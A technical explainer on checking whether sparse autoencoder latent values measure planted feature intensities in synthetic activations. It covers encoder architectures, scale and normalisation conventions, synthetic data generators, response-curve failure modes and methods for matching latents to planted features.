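# Testing whether sparse autoencoder latent values match known feature intensities

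## What a latent value is supposed to measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts a person can interpret. For each input, it produces a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a latent, and the number there is the latent's value on that input. If every input that gives a latent a nonzero value mentions dogs, people tend to call it a dog latent and to interpret a value of 6 as "more dog" than a value of 3.

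That last step is an assumption about measurement that papers often build into a definition. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe the SAE's output as a vector of "feature magnitudes". *Beyond Task Success* (2026) says a latent's value "gives the activation strength" of its feature. Testing the assumption requires knowing the true amount of each feature in each sample. Nobody knows these amounts for a real language model, so testing starts on synthetic activations, where the experimenter sets them.

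### Features as directions

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the activation and written x here. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the view of activations that SAEs are based on. In this view, properties of the input, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog", are called features, and each corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by a value.

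Chris Olah, one of the same authors, later split this picture into two requirements in the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024): features combine by addition, and a feature becomes more intense by scaling, so its vector gets longer without changing direction. He also considered requiring that a linear function can recover the intensity, up to some noise, but was not confident that this belonged in the definition. Anyone who reads a latent value as an intensity assumes something close to this third requirement.

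Recovering a feature's intensity is hard because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a reading along one direction includes contributions from other features, called interference. For example, if two unit-length directions have an inner product of 0.2 and both features have intensity 3 in a sample, the reading along either direction is 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.6. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, treat a feature stored in superposition as useful to the extent that a decoder can recover its value despite the interference.

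The synthetic data follow the same picture exactly. Each sample is

x = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the planted direction of feature i, with length 1, cᵢ is its intensity, which is never negative and is zero on most samples, and b is a constant vector. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use this form with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Olah's addition and scaling hold here by construction, so if an SAE gets the intensities wrong, nobody can blame features of some more exotic shape.

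### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation into latent values, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

z = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc

a = σ(z)

x̂ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ + b_dec

The vector z holds the pre-activations, one for each latent. The nonlinear function σ sets most of them to zero, and what remains is the vector of latent values a. Each latent j has a decoder direction wⱼ, and these directions together form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

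‖x − x̂‖² + λS(a)

where S penalises solutions with too much activity and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some versions drop the penalty, and some add an auxiliary term to revive latents that never activate.

The only reason to expect a match is that the decoder has the same form as the planted model, with aⱼ in place of cᵢ. Suppose the dictionary contains the planted directions, the two bias vectors agree, the right latents are active, and the active directions are linearly independent. Then only the planted coefficients reconstruct x exactly. But no term in the loss compares a with c, so if any of those conditions fails, or the reconstruction is only approximate, other coefficients can do as well or better on the training objective.

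Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the encoder both detects which features are active and estimates how large they are. The five common encoders differ mainly in how they combine these two tasks.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty: aⱼ = max(0, zⱼ), with S(a) = Σⱼ aⱼ. The penalty falls on the size of each value as well as on the number of active latents, which causes systematic underestimation, known as shrinkage.
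- TopK: aⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ is among the k largest pre-activations on that sample, and 0 otherwise. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fix the number of active latents this way and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK: aⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ is among the n × k largest in a batch of n samples, and 0 otherwise. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, thereby let the number of active latents vary from sample to sample, and after training they replace the batch rule with one global threshold.
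- Gated: aⱼ = 1[gⱼ > 0] · max(0, mⱼ), where gⱼ and mⱼ are two readings of x along the same encoder direction, each with its own scale and bias. The reading g switches the latent on or off and carries the L1 penalty, while m supplies the size.
- JumpReLU: aⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ > θⱼ, and 0 otherwise, with S(a) equal to the number of non-zero latents. Each latent learns its own threshold θⱼ, and the penalty ignores how far above it the value lies.

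JumpReLU, Gated and BatchTopK SAEs are trained differently, but once trained, each outputs zero up to some threshold and a linear function of x above it. Bussmann and colleagues run a trained BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE with a shared threshold, and the Gated encoder with its shared direction is mathematically a JumpReLU encoder.

### Who relies on the number

People usually work out what a latent stands for by sorting inputs by its value and reading the ones at the top, which uses only the order of the values. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) considers the case where a label made from the top contexts identifies a regime of activation but not a causal direction, so even a correct ranking leaves some questions open. Automated labelling can also depend on ratios of latent values. For example, Gao and colleagues cut a text that activates a latent down to the shortest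 ending that keeps at least half of the original activation.

*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) uses SAEs to monitor the topic of a model's text, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count monitoring among the safety applications of interpretability. The simplest monitor raises a flag when one latent exceeds a fixed cut-off. Anthropic's July *Circuits Updates* define two scores for such a detector. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present given that the detector fires, and sensitivity is the probability that the detector fires given that the concept is present.

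Other users subtract one latent value from another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) selects latents by how much the magnitude and frequency of their activations differ between inputs. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) encodes a single model's mean activation over 115 neutral prompts at each checkpoint of further training, subtracts the latent values from before that training, and treats the difference as drift.

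Latent values are also used in steering, which changes an activation while the model runs in order to change what the model does. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) clamps a latent to a chosen value. Two other papers use observed latent values to set the scale of the change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) includes displacements of 1, 2 and 5 times the largest value each latent reaches on a set of prompts. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) multiplies the steering strength by the mean non-zero latent value in each model, because the same raw number can have a large effect in one model family and a small one in another.

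### Scale is a convention

Doubling a direction and halving its coefficient leaves their product unchanged, since (c/2)(2d) = cd, so the activation can't show which pair is correct. This also causes a practical problem for an SAE with an L1 penalty. Training could make every latent value, and so the penalty, arbitrarily small by lengthening the decoder directions, without changing the reconstruction. One remedy is to force every decoder direction to length 1. Another is to let the lengths vary and weight each latent's penalty by its decoder length.

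Anthropic's interpretability team took the second route in the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, and noted that a feature's activation is then aⱼ‖wⱼ‖ rather than aⱼ. To recover the ordinary convention, the team multiplies each latent's encoder weights and bias by the length of its decoder direction, and divides the decoder direction by the same length. If a decoder direction has length 0.25 and the latent's value is 12, the comparable number is 3. A tester who skipped the conversion and compared 12 with a planted intensity of 3 would report a fourfold error where none exists. With other encoders, it is safer to multiply the final latent values by the decoder length, because rescaling TopK pre-activations before the selection can change which k are largest, and a JumpReLU threshold would have to be rescaled too.

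The planted intensities need to be defined with the same care. *SynthSAEBench* gives each feature a direction of unit length, so its coefficients can be used directly as intensities. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a feature that is present has a value between 0 and 1, but the network learns the length of the feature's direction. An SAE trained on those activations could at best recover the value times the length.

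Requiring each dᵢ to have unit length does not fix the zero point of the intensities. Moving a fixed amount of some dᵢ out of the sum and into b leaves x unchanged and lowers every intensity of feature i by that amount. The planted model fixes the zero point by defining zero to mean that the feature is absent, but an SAE's learned bias is not guaranteed to match that definition.

Scaling the inputs can distort latent values more than either. Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by one constant, which changes every latent value by the same factor. Gao and colleagues instead scale each activation to length 1, as does *Beyond Task Success*. Suppose two features are at right angles, ignoring the bias and the subtraction of the mean. If feature 1 is present alone at intensity 3, the activation has length 3 and the normalised coefficient is 1. If feature 2 is also present at intensity 4, the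 length is 5 and the coefficient of feature 1 drops to 0.6, although its intensity is still 3. Even a perfect SAE's latent values for feature 1 would therefore be 1 and 0.6. Multiplying each value by the original length of its activation gives 3 in both cases, so the tester has to save those lengths.

Equal latent values can still have different effects on a model's behaviour. *Steering grids* adds multiples of unit-length decoder directions and sets the range of coefficients by the typical length of an activation in each model. That length is about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, and the coefficients go up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively in absolute value. Even within one model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) treats the smallest coefficient that produces a fixed change in behaviour as a property of the individual feature, and some features need a far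 smaller coefficient than others. The unit-norm convention makes latent values comparable as lengths in activation space, and a test against planted intensities can check them only as lengths.

### Four ways a test can come out

After pairing a latent with a planted feature and putting both on the unit-norm scale, the tester can plot the latent value against the intensity to get the response curve. The latent value may equal the intensity, be linear in it with the wrong slope or offset, or follow a monotone but nonlinear curve, or there may be no curve at all. The values below are illustrative, and the linear case has two rows because a wrong slope and a wrong offset cause different problems.

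| Planted intensity c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Linear, wrong slope | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Linear, wrong offset (zero below c = 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Monotone but curved | 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Not a function of c | 0 or 0.8 | 0 or 2.0 | 0.8 or 2.9 | 2.0 or 3.1 | 2.9 or 4.4 |

When latent values equal feature intensities, every use above is sound as far as measurement goes. Differences and ratios between latent values match those between the intensities, and the values of two latents can be compared directly.

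A wrong slope doesn't change how a latent ranks inputs or the ratios between its values. A monitor still works if its cut-off was chosen in latent units on labelled examples, because the cut-off then accounts for the slope. The same is true when Gao and colleagues score latents on 61 yes-or-no tasks, since they first fit a weight and a bias to each latent. But a wrong slope does distort comparisons between latents whose slopes differ, and it makes steering strengths wrong. In the table, a displacement of "one maximum activation" is 2 units long, half the feature's largest true intensity.

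A wrong offset distorts the ratios between values but preserves the differences among samples where the latent is active. For example, intensities of 1 and 2 produce values of 0.5 and 1.5, so a doubling looks like a tripling. The half-strength rule for shortening texts would then discard a text that had kept exactly half of the feature. Intensities below 0.5 are not detected, and changing the cut-off cannot recover them. Apart from that loss, two constants per latent correct both linear cases, if there is a way to learn them.

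A curved response preserves the order of intensities but not the spacing between them. Ranking and cut-offs still work, because each latent value corresponds to one intensity. Near the top of the curve, though, a small error in the latent value becomes a large error in the intensity, because the step from intensity 3 to 4 changes the latent value by only 0.2. Comparing mean latent values between two sets of inputs can also give the higher score to the set with less of the feature, even if the latent ranks every single input correctly. For example, two samples at intensities 0 and 4 have a mean intensity of 2 and a mean latent value of 1.5, while two samples at 1 and 2 have a mean intensity of 1.5 and a mean latent value of 2.

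In the bottom row, the same intensity gives different values depending on what else is in the sample. A value of 2.0 can come from an intensity of 1 or 3, so even the ranking of two inputs is unreliable, and no cut-off separates intensities of 2 and above from the rest. A monitor built on such a latent may still be useful as a detector with known error rates, described by its specificity and sensitivity. Steering can also still work if the decoder direction is good and the strength is not set from the latent's values. *Steering grids*, for example, sets the strength by the length of the activation. Almost any test will show some scatter. How much it matters depends on the spread of latent values at a fixed intensity, relative to the change in latent value that a user needs to detect.

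## Generating data with planted intensities

In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, ran an early test of an SAE on planted features. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made each sample by adding together a small number of them, scaled by intensities spread evenly between 0 and 1. They then trained an SAE on these samples with an L1 penalty. Over a fairly wide range of penalty strengths, the decoder directions came close to the planted ones. They measured this by mean max cosine similarity, which takes the cosine similarity between each planted direction and the nearest decoder direction (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles) and averages it over the planted features. The published results don't compare latent values with the planted intensities, even though these were known.

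A commenter on the post pointed out that all the features shared one scale, from 0 to 1, and that features in a real network have no reason to. A team member agreed and suggested making the typical intensity decay from one feature to the next. If every feature is about equally strong, a test of latent values can't show whether an SAE loses weak features whenever strong ones are present. A TopK encoder would lose the weak ones first.

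### Sampling directly or training a network

The Conjecture data are sums of randomly sampled directions, each scaled by a sampled intensity. The same commenter proposed training a small bottleneck network instead, as Elhage and colleagues did. The network compresses a list of feature intensities into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it, and the compressed vectors become the SAE's training data. The directions are then learned rather than sampled, which seems more realistic. The team replied that random directions in 256 dimensions are already about as far apart as learned ones, so the extra training wasn't worthwhile. In a later comment the team was less confident, because hand-made data may lose some "naturalness".

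A better reason to sample directly when testing latent values is that a trained network can change the intensities before the SAE receives them. If the squeezing step is linear, h = Wc, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, feature i contributes cᵢWᵢ, where Wᵢ is column i of W. An SAE can then at best recover the intensity times the length of that column, and if the length is zero, the feature is missing from h.

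The network may also point two features in opposite directions. Another commenter expected many such pairs in a trained network with only twice as many features as dimensions, but later became less confident. If two opposite features have intensities 3 and 1, their sum is a vector of length 2 in the first feature's direction. The first feature alone at intensity 2 produces the same vector, so no method can distinguish the two cases using only the vector.

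A tester can still use such a network by taking cᵢ‖Wᵢ‖ as the true intensity and excluding features for which ‖Wᵢ‖ is close to zero. If nonlinear layers precede the bottleneck, the tester has to activate each feature alone at several intensities and measure what reaches the bottleneck. The results are easier to interpret if the SAE has already passed a test on directly sampled data.

### Directions and firing probabilities

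Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also sample directly. Their SynthSAEBench generator starts from 16,384 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions and takes 100 optimisation steps to push them apart. Afterwards, the absolute cosine similarity between a vector and its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average. They estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

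Not every generator gives its directions length 1. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) follows the Conjecture design but draws each coordinate from a standard normal distribution, and mentions no normalisation. Without normalisation, a direction in 256 dimensions has a length of about √256 = 16. A coefficient of 0.5 then adds about 8 units of the feature to the activation, so 8 is the number to compare with a latent value.

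The next choice is how often each feature occurs. In SynthSAEBench, base probabilities fall from 0.4 to 0.0005 along a power law, so a few features are common and most are rare. A sample has 34 active features on average. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that a feature's rarity can determine whether an SAE learns it at all. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and they gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the true values.

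Their experiment has a "constant" and a "variable" setting, and both names refer to firing probability. In the constant setting, every feature is active on 0.625% of samples. In the variable setting, the probabilities range from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2 (about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred). Intensities are drawn from LogNormal(0, 0.25) in both settings, so comparing the results does not measure the effect of varying intensities.

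In the constant setting, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. (In a Matryoshka SAE, the first latents must also reconstruct the input on their own.) For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a decoder direction with cosine similarity above 0.8. These three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In the variable setting, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features.

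Korznikov and colleagues then ran the same four architectures on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again had the highest mean max cosine similarity (0.64 at k = 20) and Matryoshka the lowest (0.31). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka SAEs best at recovering directions on the same benchmark, but they didn't include plain TopK, used a different recovery score, and adjusted some training settings to suit synthetic data. A single synthetic ranking is therefore weak evidence about the architectures themselves.

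A feature that no latent has learned has no response curve. Curves plotted only for matched features mostly describe common features, so a tester should report the share of unmatched features alongside them.

### Intensities, co-occurrence and hierarchy

When a SynthSAEBench feature is active, the generator draws its intensity from a normal distribution and replaces negative draws with zero:

cᵢ = zᵢ · max(0, μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ)

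Here zᵢ is 1 if the feature is on and 0 otherwise, and εᵢ is a standard normal draw. The mean μᵢ falls steadily from 5.0 for the first feature to 4.0 for the last. Each feature also has its own standard deviation σᵢ, the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. These differences only slightly address the complaint about a shared scale, since the weakest feature is still typically 80% as strong as the strongest.

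The generator decides which features occur together by drawing one vector g of correlated normal numbers per sample. Feature i switches on if gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is its firing probability and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. For pᵢ = 0.1 the threshold is 1.28. Two features with positively correlated entries in g appear together more often than chance, while each keeps its own overall frequency. The correlations come from 25 shared factors, because a full correlation matrix for 16,384 features would be slow to sample from. The draws εᵢ are independent, however, so when two correlated features occur together, a high intensity in one doesn't make a high intensity in the other more likely. A tester who wants the intensities to be correlated too has to correlate the εᵢ.

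The older generators handle this step differently, and each has a problem. The Conjecture team correlated the features' probabilities and then drew each presence independently, which produces co-occurrence only if the probabilities are redrawn for every sample. The equations in Marks and colleagues pick one group of features per sample and activate three of its members, but the text gives 36 active features, which would be three from each of the 12 groups. Counting the non-zero coefficients in the output is a useful check when reusing such a recipe.

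SynthSAEBench also arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 trees, with four children per parent and three levels below the root. A child can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". At most one child of each parent is active in a sample. The generator raises the children's sampling probabilities to compensate for the activations these rules remove.

Child intensities can also scale with the parent, and in the standard benchmark they do:

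c_child ← c_child · c_parent / μ̄_parent

where μ̄_parent is the parent's mean intensity. If a parent with mean 5 has intensity 6 in this sample and the child's own draw is 4, the child ends up at 4 × 6/5 = 4.8. The planted intensity is 4.8, so the tester has to store the coefficients after this step. Parent and child intensities now rise and fall together, which makes it harder to tell whose intensity a latent value follows.

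### Noise and offsets

SynthSAEBench adds no random noise to its activations, so any scatter in a trained SAE's latent values must come from the SAE or from the other features in the sample. This makes it a good place to start. The Conjecture team suggested two kinds of noise that might explain why its SAEs behaved differently on a real language model. The first is background noise. If it has standard deviation s in every coordinate, it adds an error with standard deviation s to a reading along any unit direction. The second kind makes a feature's direction vary from sample to sample. If the direction in one sample has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the usual direction, a feature with intensity c gives a reading of 0.9c along the usual direction, just as a weaker feature would.

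A constant offset can do more damage than either. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 100 features in 50 dimensions, activated exactly five per sample and added a fixed amount to one coordinate. The larger this offset was relative to the variation between samples, the more latents never activated. Latents whose encoder directions pointed away from the offset had negative pre-activations on every input, and training revived them very slowly. Subtracting the mean activation before training removes the problem. The constant vector in SynthSAEBench is harmless by comparison, with a length of 0.5 against an average activation length of 28.

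### Why a narrow spread hides the response curve

The experiments above differ a lot in how much a feature's intensity varies. The table also includes a toy model with 50 features at right angles to each other, whose intensities come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.15. "Relative spread" is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For SynthSAEBench, the σᵢ average 0.58 and the means average 4.5, so the relative spread is 0.58/4.5 = 0.13. The last column is the correlation between values and intensities for a hypothetical latent that only switches on and off.

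| Test | Intensity when active | Relative spread | Active samples below half the mean | Correlation for an on/off latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Normal, mean 4 to 5, cut off at 0 | about 0.1 | under 1% | 0.99 |
| Toy model with 50 features | Normal(1, 0.15) | 0.15 | under 0.1% | 0.99 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | LogNormal(0, 0.25) | about 0.25 | under 1% | 0.97 |
| Simon and colleagues | Half-normal plus 0.5 | 0.46 | 12% | 0.91 |
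| Conjecture; Marks and colleagues | Uniform(0, 1) | 0.58 | 25% | 0.87 |

The figures in the LogNormal row assume that 0.25 is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If it is the variance, the relative spread is 0.53. The SynthSAEBench row describes only features without a parent, but about two thirds of the features have one. Multiplying a child's intensity by its parent's relative intensity widens the spread, to about √(0.13² + 0.13²) = 0.18 for the child of a root.

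The on/off latent outputs a fixed number m whenever its feature is present and 0 otherwise, so it carries no information about intensity beyond presence. For a rare feature with firing probability p, mean intensity μ and relative spread v, the covariance of value and intensity over all samples is about pmμ, and their variances are about pm² and pμ²(1 + v²). The correlation is therefore about 1/√(1 + v²), which is 0.99 for a relative spread of 0.13. Even with uniform intensities, the correlation is 0.87, so a high correlation over all samples is weak evidence that a latent measures intensity.

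A narrow range of intensities also makes curves look straight. Suppose a latent's value is the square root of the intensity. Between intensities 4 and 5, the value rises from 2 to 2.236. At 4.5 it is 2.121, while a straight line between the endpoints gives 2.118, so the curve is hard to notice. Between 0 and 5 the curve is obvious, because at intensity 1.25 the value is 1.12 and the straight line gives 0.56.

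In SynthSAEBench, interference also obscures most of the variation in intensity. The squared cosine similarity of two random directions in 768 dimensions averages 1/768. In a sample with 34 active features, the other 33 have intensities of around 4.5 each, so projecting the sample onto one feature's direction gives an error of about √(33 × 4.5²/768) = 0.93. The feature's presence changes the projection by about 4.5, almost five times the error, so it is easy to detect. But among samples where the feature is present, its intensity has a standard deviation of only about 0.58, which is smaller than the error. The correlation between projection and intensity in those samples is therefore only 0.58/√(0.58² + 0.93²), or about 0.5.

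Supervised detectors do very well on this data, as that calculation suggests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic-regression probes to detect the 4,096 most common features and got an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of occurrences detected).

The same calculation for Korznikov and colleagues' data gives an error of 0.46, against a mean intensity of 1.03. The mean intensity is therefore only about two errors above zero, which makes their data a much harder test of detection, but they provide almost as little information about the response curve.

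### Widening the spread

In one SynthSAEBench experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the spread directly by giving all features the same standard deviation and raising it in steps from 0.5 to 10. They trained every SAE at an L0 of 25. At the high end, F1 and explained variance fell for every architecture, but the decoder cosine score (the average cosine similarity between matched decoder and planted directions) rose. Their explanation is that strong activations make the directions easier to find, while weak ones are hard to tell apart from interference. SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best decoder cosine score at high spread, and the researchers don't know why.

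Part of the fall in F1 may come from the labels. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the draws are negative, and the generator sets them to zero. The paper still counts a feature as present whenever zᵢ = 1. If the code does the same, about a third of the labeled occurrences add nothing to the activation. A detector that finds every real occurrence and raises no false alarms would then have a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 2 × 0.67/1.67 = 0.80.

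Setting negative draws to zero also raises the average intensity from 4.5 to about 6.6, so the better directions could come from stronger features or from more variable ones. A gamma distribution would separate these two explanations, because its spread can change while its mean stays fixed at 4.5. Its standard deviation is 0.1 times the mean with a shape parameter of 100 and equal to the mean with a shape parameter of 1. It also never produces an exact zero.

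No score in this experiment compares a latent value with an intensity. The L1 result shows why that comparison is needed, because an SAE can have the best directions of any architecture and still underestimate every intensity through shrinkage.

### A recommended design

The training data should include intensities down to near zero, for example by drawing them from a uniform distribution between 0 and a maximum that differs from feature to feature. If an SAE is trained only on intensities between 4 and 5, its thresholds will suit that range. If a latent then stays at zero for an intensity of 1, that result reflects the choice of training data more than the encoder.

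The test data need a different distribution, because random sampling produces too few weak examples. With intensities uniform between 0 and 5, only 2% of a feature's occurrences are below 0.1. If the feature is active on 0.05% of samples, only one sample in 100,000 contains such a weak occurrence. It is better to stratify by setting the feature to fixed levels, such as 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and drawing the other features as usual. With 200 samples at each of these nine levels, 500 features require 900,000 samples, which the SynthSAEBench generator can produce in about three seconds on one H100 graphics processor, at about 300,000 samples a second. If the feature has a parent, the parent must be active in all of these samples, including those at level 0, which show whether the parent alone can activate the child's latent. Averaging the error over the nine levels gives each level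 equal weight, so estimating the error on ordinary samples requires reweighting the levels by how often they occur.

A second set of samples should contain one feature at a time, x = cᵢdᵢ + b, at the same levels. If the response curve is straight here but bends or scatters in the mixtures, the other features are responsible. If it is already wrong here, the presence of other features in the sample can't be the cause. However, these isolated samples are unlike anything in the training data. A TopK encoder trained to use 25 latents per sample still selects 25 when only one feature is present, and some may have little to do with that feature. The isolated curve is therefore useful for finding the source of an error but shouldn't count towards the SAE's score. If the SAE scales its inputs to length 1, the tester also has to undo the scaling, because without the constant vector an isolated feature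 gives the same scaled input at every intensity.

All of these samples should be held out from training. This is easy with a generator, since the tester can keep the planted directions and draw new coefficients. The tester should make two held-out sets, one for pairing latents with features and fitting any slope or offset, and another for measuring the error. Using the same samples to pick the best of 4,096 latents for a feature and to measure its error would make the error look smaller than it is.

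## Matching latents to features and scoring their values

Training leaves an SAE's latents in no particular order, so latent 17 need not correspond to feature 17. Before plotting a response curve, the tester has to decide which latent to compare with which planted feature. A bad pairing can make a good latent look wrong, or match a feature with a latent that never responds to it.

### Matching by decoder direction

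Testers usually match latents to features by computing the cosine similarity between every planted direction dᵢ and every decoder direction wⱼ. The simplest rule gives each feature the latent with the highest similarity, but two features can then get the same latent. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A has similarities of 0.95 and 0.90 with latents 1 and 2, and feature B has 0.94 and 0.30. The simplest rule gives latent 1 to both features. The Hungarian algorithm gives latent 2 to A and latent 1 to B, because the total for that pairing is 0.90 + 0.94 = 1.84, while the total for the reverse pairing is 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25.

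The algorithm pairs as many features as it can, including features that the SAE never learned. Such a feature gets a leftover latent, perhaps with a similarity of 0.1, and the resulting response curve is meaningless. Requiring a minimum similarity for a valid match solves this, and Korznikov and colleagues use 0.8. If the SAE has fewer latents than there are features, some features go unmatched. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for their 16,384 features, which leaves at least three quarters of the features unmatched, and they average similarity over the matched pairs only.

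They also compute a uniqueness score by finding the closest feature to each latent, then dividing the number of different features found by the number of latents. If 4,096 latents have only 3,000 different closest features, uniqueness is 3,000/4,096 = 0.73. Their F1 scores also match each latent to its closest feature, but their direction score uses the Hungarian pairs, so the two scores for one SAE can be based on different pairings.

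### Matches that never fire

A latent can match a feature's direction almost perfectly and still be useless for reading its intensity, as Bal (2026) found in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network dropped 10 of them and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained a TopK SAE with 128 latents and k = 4 on the compressed vectors, and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity. All 22 matches passed a threshold of 0.90. But two of the matched latents, with absolute cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired when Bal presented each feature alone in 500 samples.

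The cause was the sign of the cosine, because features 1 and 8 pointed in almost exactly opposite directions and the SAE had learned one latent for their shared axis, pointing the same way as feature 1. The latent fires when feature 1 adds 0.5 to the reading along that axis, but when feature 8 is present instead, the reading is −0.5, which the encoder sets to zero. Feature 8 still looked like an excellent match because taking the absolute value dropped the sign from its cosine of −0.9997. Features 0 and 5 shared a latent in the same way.

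Training a better SAE wouldn't help, since it would only align the latent more closely with the shared axis. The tester should keep the sign of the cosine instead. Planted intensities and latent values are both non-negative here, so a latent pointing the opposite way can't be a match. Feature 8 then has to match some other latent or count as unmatched. (The latent's direction can still be useful for steering. When Bal forced it to a negative value, feature 8 rose in the network's output by 310 times the average change in the other features.)

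Hungarian matching on absolute cosines would have hidden the problem, because it assigns the shared latent to only one of the two features, possibly the wrong one. Bal let features share latents for this reason. It is worth running both methods and listing every latent that is the closest match for more than one feature. In a published SAE for GPT-2-small, Bal found one latent that was the closest match for 8 of 83 hand-written concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

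Opposite pairs are unlikely among randomly sampled directions in hundreds of dimensions, so this failure mostly concerns data from small trained networks. But a latent can also never fire because its pre-activation is never among the k largest, which are the only ones TopK keeps. Bal saw this in a deliberately poor SAE with k = 13, where 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired. The abstract describes this as up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold. That is an overstatement, because the 22 are all the matches, not just those that passed, and SAEs with this setting recovered only about 11% of the features on average. In a rerun with different numerical settings, 18 features passed and 3 of their latents never fired. These results all come from one small network, so the rates could be very different elsewhere. Still, the two near-perfect matches show that cosine similarity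 can't replace checking whether the latent fires.

That check requires only one pass of the encoder over samples containing the feature. The samples should include ordinary mixtures as well as the feature in isolation, because TopK may select a latent when its feature appears alone but not when many other features are present.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a 2026 ICML paper, shows mathematically that in a linear model with positive features, recovering a feature's direction does not imply recovering its activation pattern, or vice versa, although the two coincide under specific conditions. Bal's silent latents lie along the right axis but lack the right activity. The reverse can happen when two features at right angles always occur together with the same intensity c. Their sum is a vector of length √2 · c, which the SAE can reconstruct with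 a single latent pointing halfway between them. This latent fires exactly when each feature is present, and its value is perfectly correlated with each intensity. But its cosine similarity with either direction is only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject it.

### Matching by activity

The tester can instead correlate each latent's values with each feature's intensities across samples and run the Hungarian algorithm on the correlations. A latent that never fires has no correlation with anything, so this method won't match it to a feature. But the correlations can be misleading when features occur together. Suppose a parent feature is present in 10% of samples and its child in 8%, and the child occurs only with the parent. The correlation between their presence is √(0.08 × 0.9/(0.1 × 0.92)) = 0.88, so a latent that detects only the parent looks like a good match for the child.

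In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of score on hand-built encoders, so poor training could not explain the results. When the true factors were strongly correlated, an encoder that mixed them scored as high as 0.97. Even random codes got positive scores, because the best of many unrelated latents correlates with a factor by chance. Their expected score grows roughly as √(2 log(m)/n) for m latents and n samples. For 4,096 latents and 1,000 samples, this gives about 0.13.

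For sparse features, chance correlations can be much higher than this formula suggests. If a feature occurs in only one sample, and an unrelated latent happens to fire only on that sample, their correlation is 1. So the tester needs many occurrences of each feature, not just many samples. Repeating the matching after shuffling the order of the samples shows what scores chance alone can produce.

Scoring on the second held-out set reveals chance matches. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also deals with co-occurrence. It picks the latent most correlated with each concept in training data, then measures the correlation on test data where the concepts are independent. A latent that only follows the parent would no longer correlate with the child in the test data. However, the study's concepts are binary, so its scores don't measure how well latents track intensity.

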